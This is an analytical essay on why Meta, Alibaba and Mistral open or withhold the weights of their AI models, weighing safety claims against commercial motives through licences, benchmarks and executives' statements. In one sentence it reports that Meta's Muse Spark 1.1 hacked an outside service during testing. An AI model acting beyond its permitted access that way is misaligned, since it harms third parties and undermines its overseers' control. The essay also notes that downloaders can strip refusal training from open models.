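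On 12 October Meta launched two closed models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, trained at its gigawatt-scale Prometheus data centre. Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier* reports that Wonder scored 52 and Wonder Full 56 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests of ability. The leader, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58.

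Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October. The Straits Times' *Meta unveils new ‘open’ AI model to rival Chinese competition* reports Meta's claim that the model rivals the leading Chinese models and sometimes outperforms them. Lambert ranks it lower, behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 and near DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, but calls it smarter than Mistral Large 4, which scored 38 on the same index. Muse Wonder's lead over Muse Spark Open was therefore probably a little under 14 points.

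### Which model did Meta publish?

The name "Muse Spark Open" has no version number, and some observers suspected that it was 1.3, damaged by the extra safety training. Lambert thinks it was much more likely a version of 1.2. He infers this from its score, which is only one point below 1.2's, and from Wang's statement in August that Meta was preparing to open 1.2. A post by Meta's own engineers supports him, since its title is PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). (PyTorch is the software that many researchers use to build and train models, and Meta created it.)

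The engineers add that Muse Spark Open has the same base model as Muse Spark 1.3. A base model is what the first and longest stage of training produces, before the developer teaches the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse requests. Models learn much of their factual knowledge at this stage, including about viruses and chemistry, so someone who retrains Muse Spark Open may get answers about biology close to those of 1.3. The two models may differ more at long tasks such as hacking, where later training can add a good deal of skill.

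If Meta was holding back 1.3 because of its biological knowledge, publishing a closely related model gave up much of the protection. By October, Meta also can't have been very worried about revealing the design, though that was probably one of its reasons for secrecy in April. Releasing one model and withholding the other makes more sense commercially, because customers who want the better-trained version still have to get it from Meta.

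### What supports the claim that release was safe?

Before adding safeguards, Meta had treated Muse Spark 1.1 as high risk for chemical and biological weapons and possibly for hacking. Constantin reports that 1.1 hacked an outside service during testing, though he mostly blames a testing supplier that had left its systems online with safeguards disabled. Version 1.2 came out a month later and probably doesn't contain much less knowledge of these subjects.

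Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports "strong safeguards across risk categories measured" after Meta gave the open version extra safety training. The model card, a technical summary that Lambert quotes, recommends that companies add their own guardrails.

The extra training can make the model refuse more reliably, but anyone who downloads the model can undo that training, as OpenAI's researchers did with gpt-oss. Meta expected people to alter the model, and on launch day its TorchTitan software already supported further training of Muse Spark Open. An attacker could have used other tools, so TorchTitan adds little danger, but its support for further training makes it more important to test altered versions of the model.

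Meta's launch post gives no result for such a test. It says the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release" and refers readers to the model card for detailed results. Meta promises a full evaluation report "soon", so people could download the weights before that report was available.

Meta may have had to run the test before Muse Spark Open could pass the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. Version 2 of the company's earlier framework, from April, required it to retrain a model in the dangerous area before an open release. If the newer framework has the same requirement, Meta must have retrained Muse Spark Open, tested it and found the remaining risk acceptable. If not, the model could have passed because of refusals that a downloader can remove.

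Even with such a test, Meta would need to explain whether the risk fell because of better safeguards, harder tests or different thresholds. Meta did not explain this in its launch post, so readers mostly have to take its word that the release was safe until it shows test results in biology, chemistry and hacking for a retrained copy of the model.

A better public argument for the release is that Muse Spark Open probably added little risk, unless it happened to be unusually good at something dangerous. When Meta published it, attackers could already download Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which were stronger in general. Lambert counts more than 20 Chinese open-weight models that would have been better than the best Western one without that week's American releases. However, Meta's April framework excluded this argument, so Meta could not rely on it unless it had since changed the rule.

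### The licence

Meta released Muse Spark Open under its own Muse Model License. Meta describes the license's commercial terms as "limited" and says they let many developers use the model for free. Four of the license's conditions help show what the company was worried about.

| Clause | What it addresses |
|---|---|
| Companies above a revenue threshold need a separate agreement to sell access | Competition |
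| Products must display "Built with Muse" | Competition, through publicity |
| Users must accept a policy on acceptable use | Misuse |
| The conditions also cover outputs and derived models | Both |

Lambert gives the revenue threshold as $20 million a month across the whole business, while Financial Express gives it as $20 million over 12 months, including affiliated companies. A hosting company that earns $100 million a year would need Meta's agreement only under the Financial Express version. That version is probably right, because it describes the clause in more detail and closely resembles Moonshot's threshold for Kimi K3, whereas a monthly limit of that size appears in Mistral's licence for Devstral 2. The difference hardly matters for judging Meta's motive. A criminal group's revenue has nothing to do with how dangerous it is, so either threshold is about who profits from selling the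 model.

The new licence threshold is also evidence of a change at Meta. It applies to ordinary cloud hosts, whereas the user limit in Llama 2's licence affected only a few giant competitors. Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that openness didn't hurt Meta's revenue, but that argument no longer applied by October 2026, when Meta was selling access and its licence protected those sales.

The "Built with Muse" label brings Meta publicity if developers display it. It might help investigators trace a harmful product to the model, but someone planning harm would leave it off.

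Of the four clauses, only the acceptable-use policy is aimed mainly at misuse, and criminals can ignore it as they can other such policies.

The terms on outputs are harder to interpret. Lambert says the conditions extend to the model's outputs and to anything derived from the model, which leaves companies unsure whether they can safely use its answers as training data. According to Financial Express, developers may use Muse Spark Open to distil smaller models, but large companies need an agreement before they sell access to the results. The two accounts are compatible if a distilled model inherits the conditions of the original. Such a rule would stop a host from avoiding the agreement by training a near-copy and selling access to that instead. On paper, it would also stop people from using a near-copy to escape the use policy.

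If Financial Express is right about distillation, Meta has become more relaxed about competitors learning from its open models, since Llama 2's licence forbade using the model to train others. TechCentral.ie reports that Wang expects Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open and considers foreign adoption of its principles a good outcome. Less than a year earlier, some people at Meta had reportedly been annoyed that DeepSeek borrowed from Llama's design, but Meta has less to lose by sharing a design when it has a better one.

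European law gave Meta little reason to release the model under this kind of licence. TechCentral.ie links the release to the EU AI Act's exemptions for open-source models, but Constantin explains that a licence with a non-commercial clause or user thresholds does not qualify. A revenue threshold would probably disqualify a licence for the same reason.

### What Wang and Zuckerberg said

In the week of the release, Wang said that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance, according to TechCentral.ie, which cites Bloomberg. "Security" could mean preventing misuse or protecting company secrets. "Performance" is even less clear. He may have meant that Meta can run a model better on its own servers, or that it wants to keep its lead over competitors. Either way, he gave a reason other than danger, which makes his statement more credible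 than a pure safety claim would have been.

As reported, the policy also depends on how a model ranks among Meta's own models. When Meta builds a better model, the older one becomes less valuable to the company but no less dangerous. Withholding whichever model is currently best therefore looks more commercial than safety-driven. Rank could still be a rough guide to danger, since a company has had the least time to study its newest model, and outsiders are less likely to have an open equivalent. If that was Wang's reasoning, Meta should be able to say what it still has to learn about Wonder before it could publish the weights.

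In September, Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed its Muse model by several months for safety and security checks, which is evidence that the company will give up time for safety. He can't have meant the weights of version 1.2, because Meta had promised them only about five weeks earlier. He may have meant another Muse product, but a delayed launch doesn't show why Meta kept the weights closed afterwards.

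On the Sources podcast he suggested that it could be dangerous if competitors keep their most powerful models secret. TechCentral.ie contrasts this with Meta's decision to keep Wonder proprietary. The contrast is fair if by "secret" he meant that the weights are closed. But he may have meant that some laboratories keep their best models for themselves and a few partners. Wonder is not secret in that sense, because developers can pay to use it through Meta's API. The remark would then be an argument for selling access widely, which Meta was already doing.

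### Was Meta waiting for safeguards or for a better product?

Meta promised the weights of 1.2 within a few weeks but took about nine, perhaps because the safety work took longer than expected. Training a model to refuse without outside guardrails and then testing it again could easily take several weeks. Before 1.3 was on sale, Meta had already committed to opening 1.2. If it only needed a stronger closed product to sell, it could have published the older model's weights when 1.3 arrived in early September, but it waited another six weeks.

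Alternatively, Meta may have been waiting for Muse Wonder in particular. If the safeguards alone set the date and were equally likely to be ready on any day in the nine weeks from 24 August, the chance of a release within the three days after Wonder's launch would be 3 in 63, or about 5 percent. This rough calculation overstates the case that Meta was waiting for Wonder, because companies often group their announcements and Meta had other reasons to choose that week. It had worked with Apple to make the model run on new Mac Studio computers. Lambert also points out that Meta released its weights before Mistral and the American start-up Reflection, which had announced models but not yet published them.

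By then Meta had much less to lose from opening 1.2. Vercel's *Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor* lists a version of the same model at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens, for customers who let Meta train on their inputs and outputs. Muse Wonder's output tokens cost 100 times as much. The comparison exaggerates the difference in value, since Contributor customers also give Meta their data, but a host that undercut Meta on 1.2 would still take far less income from it than one selling Wonder. Meta could also expect plenty of users. Lambert finds that companies adopt Western open models much more than Chinese ones of similar size and performance.

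The two explanations can both be partly right. The extra training is good evidence that Meta considered what would happen once the guardrails were gone, and it may have delayed the release. It lowered the model's score on the index by only about one point, if Lambert has identified it correctly, so Meta gave up little performance for safety. But safeguards explain the choice of model less well. Meta opened the model it could release with little commercial loss, attached a revenue condition to it, and kept another model built on the same base closed. Commercial considerations probably decided which model Meta would open, while safety work affected its final form and perhaps its release date.

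This could change if Meta publishes a convincing test of a retrained Muse Spark Open and gives a specific reason why 1.3 or Wonder would fail it. Muse Spark 1.3 is easier to judge because it has so much in common with Muse Spark Open. If Meta opens 1.3 with the same safety training soon after launching a successor to Wonder, that would support the commercial explanation. Keeping it closed long after it stopped earning money would be harder to explain that way.

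## Why did Alibaba close its Qwen Max models and then open one?

Meta opened a Muse Spark model only after it had better ones to sell. Alibaba was bolder in August 2026, when it published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max while that was still its best model. Three months later it launched a successor, Qwen4-Max, and kept it closed. The August release is especially useful for judging Alibaba's motives because the model it opened was more capable than those it had previously withheld.

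### A paid tier above the open models

Alibaba has published Qwen weights since 2023, but before 2026 it was already selling its top models as closed products. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* dates the Max line to January 2025 and says Alibaba offered it only through its API and chat app, while releasing the weights of smaller models. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) instead calls Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, the first major Alibaba model to launch without open weights. The earlier date is probably right, since The Decoder's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-Max, its largest and most capable AI model to date* noted at the time that many other Qwen models weren't open either.

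Alibaba described its commercial and open models as ordinary product tiers. In documentation from late 2025, Alibaba Cloud told customers that its commercial models had the latest capabilities and improvements compared with the open versions.

In February 2026, five months after launching Qwen3-Max, Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.5-397B, which performed about as well as Qwen3-Max and ran up to 19 times faster, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's free Qwen3.5*. Alibaba therefore doesn't seem to have a fixed limit on how capable an open model may be. The delay could have been meant to give it a commercial head start, or Alibaba could have been waiting until rivals' open models were about as good.

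### The closures of spring 2026

Around 1 April 2026, Alibaba launched three closed models within three days. According to Jordamøn, they were an improved image generator; Qwen3.5-Omni, which handles several kinds of media; and Qwen3.6-Plus, for agentic work. Alibaba said it would keep publishing open models in "developer-friendly sizes".

Alibaba then withheld the weights of Qwen3.6-Max-Preview and Qwen3.7-Max, but published the weights of two smaller Qwen3.6 models with 27 billion and 35 billion parameters. It also began charging for Qwen Code, a tool that lets programmers use a model from the command line, as *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* reports.

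Alibaba was extending its existing policy of withholding weights to more of its products. It had released its first Qwen image model under Apache 2.0 but kept the newer ones closed. It did the same with its Wan video models. People had downloaded the open versions, 2.1 and 2.2, more than 30 million times, but Alibaba sold only access to version 2.5 and later. It didn't release the 2.5 weights even after more than 100 developers backed a public request for them.

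Alibaba's decision to close these media models looks mainly commercial. They are a fairly good test of whether safety or revenue was the motive, because a video generator can't help anyone make a virus or break into a network. It can produce fraudulent or abusive videos, which is a real reason for caution, but the open versions could already do some of that. Alibaba could also charge film-makers and advertisers for the new versions.

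Alibaba needed revenue. Jordamøn links the closures to the company's goal of $100 billion in annual cloud revenue within five years and its pledge to spend $53 billion on AI infrastructure over three years. In March, Alibaba had raised cloud storage prices by up to 34 percent and launched Wukong, a platform of AI agents for businesses, which was due to use Qwen3.6-Plus.

Leaders of the Qwen team also left in March. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* mentions this turnover and suggests that Alibaba now cared more about earning money from its best models than about reaching as many people as possible. The policy of keeping Max models closed was already more than a year old, so the departures can't explain why it began, but they may help explain why Alibaba extended it, if the people who left had favoured open releases.

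### What Alibaba said about the cloud business

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said more about why open models pay than about why closed ones do. On a call with investors in August 2026, he said that a thriving open-source ecosystem increases demand for Alibaba's cloud services, "creating a virtuous cycle", according to Statementdog's transcript, *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2027 Q1 法說會逐字稿* (2026). A company that builds a product on Qwen needs servers, storage and databases, all of which Alibaba rents out. Before the reversal, Wu had similarly argued that developers who ran open Qwen models on their own machines also needed the cloud for finished products.

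The cloud business grew faster in each of the quarters below.

| Quarter ending | Cloud revenue | Growth over a year | Qwen's best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | RMB39.8 billion | 34% | Closed |
| December 2025 | RMB43.3 billion | 36% | Closed |
| June 2026 | RMB48.4 billion | 45% | Closed |
| September 2026 | RMB61.0 billion | 53% | Open from August |

The first two figures come from Alibaba Cloud, the third from Alibaba Group (2026), and the last from The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*. The 2026 figures include Alibaba's chip unit, so they aren't fully comparable with the 2025 figures.

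Asianet Newsable's *BABA Stock Edges Lower Premarket After Q2 Earnings* reports that revenue from AI products alone rose from RMB12.4 billion in the June quarter to RMB17.9 billion in the September quarter, so opening Qwen3.8-Max evidently did no great damage. It may not have helped much either, because the weights were available for only about half the quarter and growth was already accelerating. Wu had also said that customers wanted more computing power than Alibaba could supply, so revenue depended partly on how fast the company could install chips.

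Alibaba also had less to lose from an open flagship than a company that only sells its own model. In August its sales of hosted models and applications were running at more than RMB16 billion a year. That was roughly a third of the annual rate for all its AI products in the June quarter, which was RMB49.5 billion. According to Statementdog's summary of the call, managers said that other companies' models brought in a considerable part of the revenue from model access, at profit margins similar to those on Alibaba's own. Alibaba Cloud was already hosting Moonshot's Kimi K3, so Alibaba might lose very little if a customer switched from Qwen to K3 and stayed on its servers.

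The Qwen models may not have paid for themselves. In the June quarter, the Alibaba division that develops Qwen and runs its consumer app lost RMB13.9 billion, partly on marketing, while the cloud division made a profit of RMB5.6 billion. Charging for its best model could bring Alibaba revenue to offset that loss, but giving the model away could also make sense if it increased use of Alibaba's cloud servers.

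Commentators say Alibaba closed the Max models to make money. Wu did not admit this in the remarks, but it is a reasonable inference because Alibaba sold the models, called them commercial and was open about wanting more revenue.

### The missing safety explanation

Before Qwen4-Max, Alibaba doesn't appear to have cited danger as a reason for closing a Max model, or to have published tests of whether one could help with an attack. This is only weak evidence against the safety explanation, because Chinese developers rarely publish such tests for any model. According to Kiến Thức's *Alibaba phát hành rộng rãi mô hình AI Qwen4-Max*, an October 2026 SemiAnalysis report found that leading Chinese developers had published safety results for 3.6 percent of 857 releases.

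Alibaba could have found something alarming in private and kept quiet about it. What it did in August makes that much less likely.

### Opening the stronger model

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in late July 2026. Alibaba was selling Qwen3.8-Max by 3 August, and *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time* (Lv, 2026) reported the next day that the company planned to release its weights the following week. By 13 August, anyone could download the model.

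This is close to a natural experiment, because it lets outsiders compare two similar cases even though nobody arranged the change for research. Alibaba had launched Qwen3.7-Max less than three months earlier and kept it closed. If Alibaba withheld every model above a certain level of ability, the stronger of the two should have been the closed one.

| Test | Qwen3.7-Max (closed) | Qwen3.8-Max (opened) |
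|---|---|---|
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 74.5 | 86.6 |
| Software engineering (DeepSWE 1.1) | 21.6 | 56.6 |
| Reproducing AI research (PaperBench) | 64.8 | 93.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 92.4 | 92.6 |
| General ability (Artificial Analysis index) | 47 | 58 |

The first four rows come from the model card by Qwen, Alibaba's model team, and the last from *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. Developers' own scores depend heavily on the test setup. Alibaba reported a DeepSWE score of 56.6 for Qwen3.8-Max in August, but 69.3 in the launch charts for its successor, which TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026) reproduces. But the independent scores from Artificial Analysis also show a big improvement.

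None of these tests measures danger directly. But Qwen3.8-Max was far better than Qwen3.7-Max at long programming tasks, which require many of the same skills as hacking, and no worse at science questions. Any dangerous ability that would have justified closing Qwen3.7-Max was probably present in Qwen3.8-Max too. A capability limit therefore doesn't explain both decisions, unless Alibaba raised the limit or found a better safeguard between them.

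Competition easily explains both decisions. When Alibaba launched Qwen3.7-Max, it was the best Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index, and customers couldn't download a comparable model. By August they could download K3, which scored 60 on the index, compared with 58 for Qwen3.8-Max. A closed Qwen3.8-Max would have competed with a slightly better model that any approved host could sell. Alibaba would have lost fewer sales by opening its model than in the spring, and it could win back developers who had moved to Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek.

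A safety policy based on marginal risk would have led to the same timing, since attackers could already get K3, so the timing doesn't show which explanation is right. But Alibaba gave no sign of having compared its model's dangers with K3's, which counts against the safety explanation. OpenAI published such a comparison for gpt-oss, whereas the Qwen3.8-Max card has dozens of scores for coding, law, finance and health but none for dangerous capabilities. It also compares the model with three American rivals and with Qwen3.7-Max, but not with K3, the model that mattered most for marginal risk.

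### Other possible reasons for the reversal

The Qwen3.8-Max model card describes no safety work that might explain why Alibaba opened the model. Alibaba kept some features for the hosted version, but they look more like reasons to pay for it than like hazards. The open model handles only text, while the hosted one also accepts images, can answer without first writing out its reasoning, and has built-in tools. The hosted version accepts a million tokens by default, compared with about 262,000 for the open one, though users can extend that to roughly a million.

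Alibaba can't have considered image input a serious danger in itself, though images could conceivably help someone struggling with a laboratory procedure. The company opened a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, at the same time with all its features, including image input.

Alibaba may also have hurried to publish the weights because it expected a government ban on doing so. Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026) points out that American officials were scrutinising K3 and that China's commerce ministry had hinted at new export rules on AI. However, no public evidence shows that Alibaba expected a ban, and K3 is enough to explain the timing.

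The cloud argument is better documented because Wu made it himself, but it doesn't easily explain the timing. If open models brought customers to Alibaba's servers in August, they presumably did so in May as well, when Alibaba was still withholding its best ones. Cloud demand can explain why Alibaba could afford the reversal, but something else must have triggered it, and the obvious change was K3.

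Alibaba may also have been thinking of its shareholders, since it launched a $10 billion share sale in August. Forkast reports that the shares rose 7 percent in Hong Kong when the weights came out. But investors also welcomed Meta's first closed model, so they may like strong models whether open or closed. Alibaba is unlikely to have opened its flagship mainly for a few days' gain in the share price.

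### The Qwen3.8-Max licence

Alibaba wrote a new licence for Qwen3.8-Max that lets anyone download the model but restricts who may sell it. The company used Apache 2.0 for the 27-billion-parameter model.

| | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Qwen3.8-Max License |
| Selling access to the model | Free for any company | Separate licence needed above $50 million in revenue over 12 months |
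| Work or coding assistants | Free for any company | The same $50 million limit |
| Crediting Qwen in large products | No special rule | Required above 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue |
| Features in the download | All | Text only |

According to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*, the $50 million threshold applies to a company's total revenue, not just what it earns from Qwen. Nearly every big cloud company exceeds it. Forkast explains that "model as a service" in the licence covers fine-tuning as well as ordinary use, so a large host can't avoid the clause by selling customised versions. Forkast found no restrictions on where people may use the model.

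The clause protects Alibaba's API and QwenWork, an assistant for office tasks that Alibaba introduced with the model. As with Muse Spark Open and K3, a business of any size can use the model internally without a separate agreement, so the clause is aimed at competitors, not misuse.

Earlier Qwen licences were mostly more generous. According to Open Source For You, customers could run open Qwen models for free on their own hardware under Apache 2.0, and Alibaba charged only for models on its own cloud. But Qwen (2024) released Qwen2.5-3B under a research licence, and it is hard to see what danger such a small model could have posed. Alibaba was already willing to restrict commercial use when it suited the company.

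Alibaba's terms are more lenient than Moonshot's. A hosting company with $30 million in revenue can sell access to Qwen3.8-Max without Alibaba's permission, but needs Moonshot's agreement to sell K3. This might persuade smaller hosts to promote Qwen. Alibaba risks little by allowing this, because smaller hosts are unlikely to take much business from a cloud company of its size, and it can still ask large hosts for a share of their revenue.

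When Alibaba opened its flagship, it gave up exclusive control of the model but tried to keep some of the income. This is consistent with Alibaba having decided that it could no longer profit from keeping the model closed. The clauses are much weaker evidence about safety, since a careful developer might add them to a model it had already judged safe.

### Qwen4-Max

Alibaba kept the weights of its next flagship, Qwen4-Max, closed. It launched the model through its own services on 16 November 2026 and said only that smaller Qwen4 models would soon have open weights. Qwen3.8-Max was therefore the only Max model that Alibaba had opened by then.

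This time Alibaba said a lot about safety. *Alibaba says Qwen4-Max cuts task costs by 60%, boosts cyber safeguards* (Singh, 2026) reports that the company filtered the training data by purpose, keeping material on finding and fixing software flaws and removing material on attacks. Alibaba also added training against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. *Alibaba presenta su nuevo modelo de IA, Qwen4-Max* (ABC Color, 2026) reports that Alibaba's own experts concluded the model was much better at cyber defence and safer against offensive use.

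The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* links these measures to recent incidents that had raised fears about open-weight models and hacking. The same fears could have persuaded Alibaba to withhold the weights. However, Alibaba announced that its internal tests had found no evidence that Qwen4-Max would significantly help users with dangerous tasks. A developer that closes a model because of danger would normally report such evidence.

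The two claims could be compatible if Alibaba had tested only the hosted service, with its filters and monitoring in place. TecAdmin notes that Alibaba had not yet published a technical report or a model card, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had also tested the model without those safeguards. If it had, and found no serious danger, it had little safety reason to keep the weights private.

Filtering the training data is also an odd precaution for a model that will stay closed, because the main advantage of filtering is that it still works after someone downloads the weights. Alibaba may have wanted the extra protection anyway, or it may have prepared the data with its smaller open models in mind. Either way, the filtering is evidence that somebody at Alibaba took misuse seriously, but not that Alibaba withheld the weights for that reason.

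The model's position in the market fits the earlier decisions. The table uses different rankings, so the places are only roughly comparable.

| Model | Place among Chinese models at launch | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | First, on the Artificial Analysis index | Closed |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Second, behind Kimi K3 on the same index | Opened |
| Qwen4-Max | First, on Arena.ai's preliminary ranking | Closed |

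In three launches, Alibaba kept its flagship closed whenever it led the Chinese market and opened it otherwise. The sample is small, but it fits Habibi's finding that developers are less likely to open a model with a big lead over the open competition. Marginal risk would again predict the same decisions, but it is a less convincing explanation for Qwen4-Max because Alibaba itself said the danger was small.

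If Alibaba withheld the weights for commercial reasons, it wasn't doing so to raise prices. Qwen4-Max cost $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens at launch, a quarter less than Qwen3.8-Max had cost. It uses about a quarter fewer parameters for each token, so Alibaba may have earned about the same margin at the lower price. Because the weights were private, no other host could undercut Alibaba.

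## Why has Mistral opened some flagships and sold others?

Mistral has switched between open and closed flagships more often than Alibaba has. Medium 3 is the most informative of its closed models, because the public couldn't download it but paying customers could run it on their own machines. The table shows how the terms for businesses have changed.

| Model | Date | Public download? | Businesses that had to buy access or a licence |
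|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | Yes | None |
| Large | February 2024 | No | All |
| Large 2 | July 2024 | Yes | All, since only research was free |
| Medium 3 | May 2025 | No | All |
| Large 3 | December 2025 | Yes | None |
| Medium 3.5 | April 2026 | Yes | Those with high revenue |
| Large 4 | October 2026 | Yes, 23 days after the API launch | Those selling access to it |

### What the founders said about money

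Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive and co-founder, explained why the company's early models were open at a conference in Singapore in 2025. Computer Weekly's *How Mistral is driving growth through open source and enterprise AI* reports that he wanted businesses and governments to be able to customise and control AI without depending on anyone else, and that publishing models was "the natural way of doing that". The first model, Mistral 7B, could run on a laptop, and Mistral AI's *Mistral Models* lists it under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

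Mensch called open source a "huge advantage for business" but acknowledged a trade-off between openness and making money. Mistral sells API access, an assistant called Le Chat, and a platform that customers can run on machines with no outside connection. Most of its business, however, comes from helping companies use AI. These are all commercial considerations, but Mensch was speaking to business people and was likely to focus on business.

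Customers had reason to pay for the first Mistral Large. *Mistral Large*, a summary of the launch, says that Mistral ranked the model second only to GPT-4 among those available through an API. Five months later, Mistral published the weights of its successor, Large 2, for research. It had released Codestral, a coding model, on similar terms that spring. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Mistral AI* records that people could download Codestral for research and testing, and that companies could ask for a commercial licence.

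Such terms protect sales but do little to prevent misuse. If the first Large had been too dangerous to publish, its stronger successor should have been too, unless circumstances had changed. They had, because Meta published its largest Llama 3.1 model the day before Large 2 came out. That release reduced both the danger Large 2 would add and the price Mistral could charge for it.

### Did Microsoft require the closure?

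Mistral announced the first Mistral Large together with a partnership with Microsoft, which began selling the model through its cloud service, Azure. Microsoft also invested €15 million, which was to convert into shares in Mistral's next funding round. In June 2024 Mistral raised money at a valuation of €6 billion, according to Microsoft. At that valuation, €15 million would buy 0.25% of the company.

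Microsoft's deal with Mistral still interested regulators because Microsoft was already OpenAI's biggest backer. The European Commission said it would look at the agreement, and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority asked for comments on whether it amounted to a merger. In May 2024, the British regulator decided that Microsoft had not gained enough influence over Mistral to justify a merger investigation.

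That decision makes it unlikely that Microsoft could dictate Mistral's general strategy. But Microsoft could still have made closed weights a condition of selling one model, as even a small investor can. No such condition is publicly known.

There is better evidence that keeping the weights private suited Microsoft, since other clouds couldn't sell Large without Mistral's permission. But Microsoft may have benefited from the decision without asking for it, and Mistral had its own reason to prevent competition from other hosts.

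Microsoft's later conduct suggests that it didn't need closed weights. The release of Large 2 is weak evidence, because its research licence still stopped other clouds from selling the model. Large 3 is stronger evidence, because any cloud could sell it under Apache 2.0, and Microsoft advertised that licence and told customers they could export the weights to their own machines. Large 4 is also available through Microsoft's AI service. But by December 2025, almost two years had passed since the first deal, and Microsoft may have wanted different terms in 2024.

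### Medium 3 on the customer's machines

Mistral gave up much of its control over Medium 3 when it let customers host the model themselves. It probably would not have advertised self-hosting if it had withheld the weights mainly because they were dangerous.

A note at the bottom of the launch announcement, which Willison noticed, is even better evidence. In it, Mistral hinted that it would "open" a large model within weeks and boasted that Medium 3 already beat open flagships such as Llama 4 Maverick. Mistral was therefore withholding a medium-sized model while planning to publish a bigger and presumably more capable one. A company trying to limit dangerous capabilities would normally withhold the more capable model instead. Large 3 took almost seven months, and safety work could have caused some of that delay, but the note shows what Mistral intended when it closed Medium 3.

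Someone who favours the safety explanation can reply that contracts let a seller vet its buyers. Suppose one user in 10,000 wants to cause harm. If the 91,000 monthly downloads of Medium 3.5 all came from different people, about nine of them would want to cause harm. A hundred corporate customers would probably include no such user. A company worried about misuse could therefore still sell copies if it chose its customers carefully.

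Mistral's handling of a later model suggests what such vetting looks like. Alongside Large 4, it built a variant for advanced cybersecurity work, such as breaking into a client's systems to find weaknesses. Le Café du Geek's *Mistral Large 4 dévoile ses poids* (2026) reports that Mistral acknowledged the risk of helping real attackers and reserved this variant for selected partners under contract. These partners may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. One partner, the security company Orange Cyberdefense, also says it will control access, keep records and leave critical actions to human experts.

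Mistral doesn't appear to have announced anything similar for Medium 3. The vetting argument shows that Mistral could have had a safety reason, but it isn't evidence that it did. The sale of copies and the plan to open a larger model suggest that revenue was the decisive reason.

Safety is a much better explanation for withholding the cybersecurity variant than for withholding Medium 3, because Mistral named a danger and restricted what the variant's customers could do. The variant also has a commercial purpose, since Orange gets early access and plans to use it to build services for companies and public bodies.

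### Why customers want control

Mistral can't rely on having the best model. In April 2026, Forbes Hrvatska's *Kako je francuski Mistral mimo Amerike uspio izgraditi AI carstvo* reported that Mistral's best model would lose on one popular benchmark to a version of Anthropic's Claude released nine months earlier. Open models from DeepSeek and Alibaba were also ahead. Mistral sells independence instead, and its engineers install and maintain systems that keep each customer's data inside that customer's company.

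Big organisations have practical reasons to want a model they can run on their own servers. Zonebourse's *Mistral AI menacée de disparaître ?*, which discusses an interview Mensch gave to The Economist, says that ministries, armies and large companies are choosing infrastructure as well as a model. They care about confidentiality, adapting the model to their work, and being able to keep using it. The last concern became more concrete in June 2026, when the United States temporarily restricted access to some American models and cut off some foreign users of two Anthropic models. A supplier or government can't switch off a copy on the customer's own server in the same way.

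Mensch adds that companies selling closed models can learn how their customers' businesses work and then compete with those customers. The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Mensch says proprietary AI models give labs a front-row seat* calls his arguments valid but points out that he is promoting his own business. That interest is a reason to be careful with the accusation, but it doesn't make his account of what Mistral sells less useful.

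However, a customer that wants control needs only its own copy of the weights, which Mistral can provide without publishing them. It did this with Medium 3 under a private contract. The demand for control therefore better explains why Mistral offers self-hosting than why it publishes weights.

A public release gives customers some extra assurance. They can try the model before negotiating, and they can hire another company to maintain it. If the licence allows commercial use, they can also keep using the model even if Mistral fails or a competitor buys the company. According to Inc. Russia (2026), Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice-president of science, told TechCrunch that outsiders can check an open model more easily. These advantages matter more for a young company than for one the size of Microsoft, whose survival few customers doubt.

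Mistral also gives up relatively little revenue by releasing weights, because a manufacturer that downloads them for free may still pay for help connecting the model to its factory software. Mistral has even begun selling access to other developers' models. Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models* dates this to August 2026, when Mistral had gone months without a major release of its own.

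### Three licences in eleven months

Mistral was most generous with Large 3, a 675-billion-parameter model that Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) announced under Apache 2.0 along with three small models. The terms for its biggest models then became stricter, while the smaller ones stayed free. In March 2026, Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (2026) announced that model under Apache 2.0 and described the license as part of a continuing commitment to openness.

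Mistral's licence for Medium 3.5 restricts use by companies with high revenue, so it is less permissive than press accounts from April may suggest. heise online calls it a "modified MIT license", a description ConductAtlas quotes from Mistral's model card. The ordinary MIT licence lets companies of any size use and sell what they download. Mistral's modified MIT licence for Devstral 2 bars companies with revenue above $20 million a month even from internal use.

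If the same limit applies to Medium 3.5, many of Mistral's most valuable customers can't use the public download without a separate agreement. According to heise, Mistral aimed the model at customers who want European control of their data, low API prices and the option of self-hosting. While a small firm can self-host the model for free, a large bank would have to negotiate, much as it did for Medium 3, though it could now inspect the weights first.

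According to news.at, Large 4's licence requires an agreement only from companies that offer the model as a service. A large bank can therefore run Large 4 internally without paying, while a small hosting company has to make a deal. These terms fit the promise of control better than the Medium 3.5 licence does, and they protect Mistral's own hosting business.

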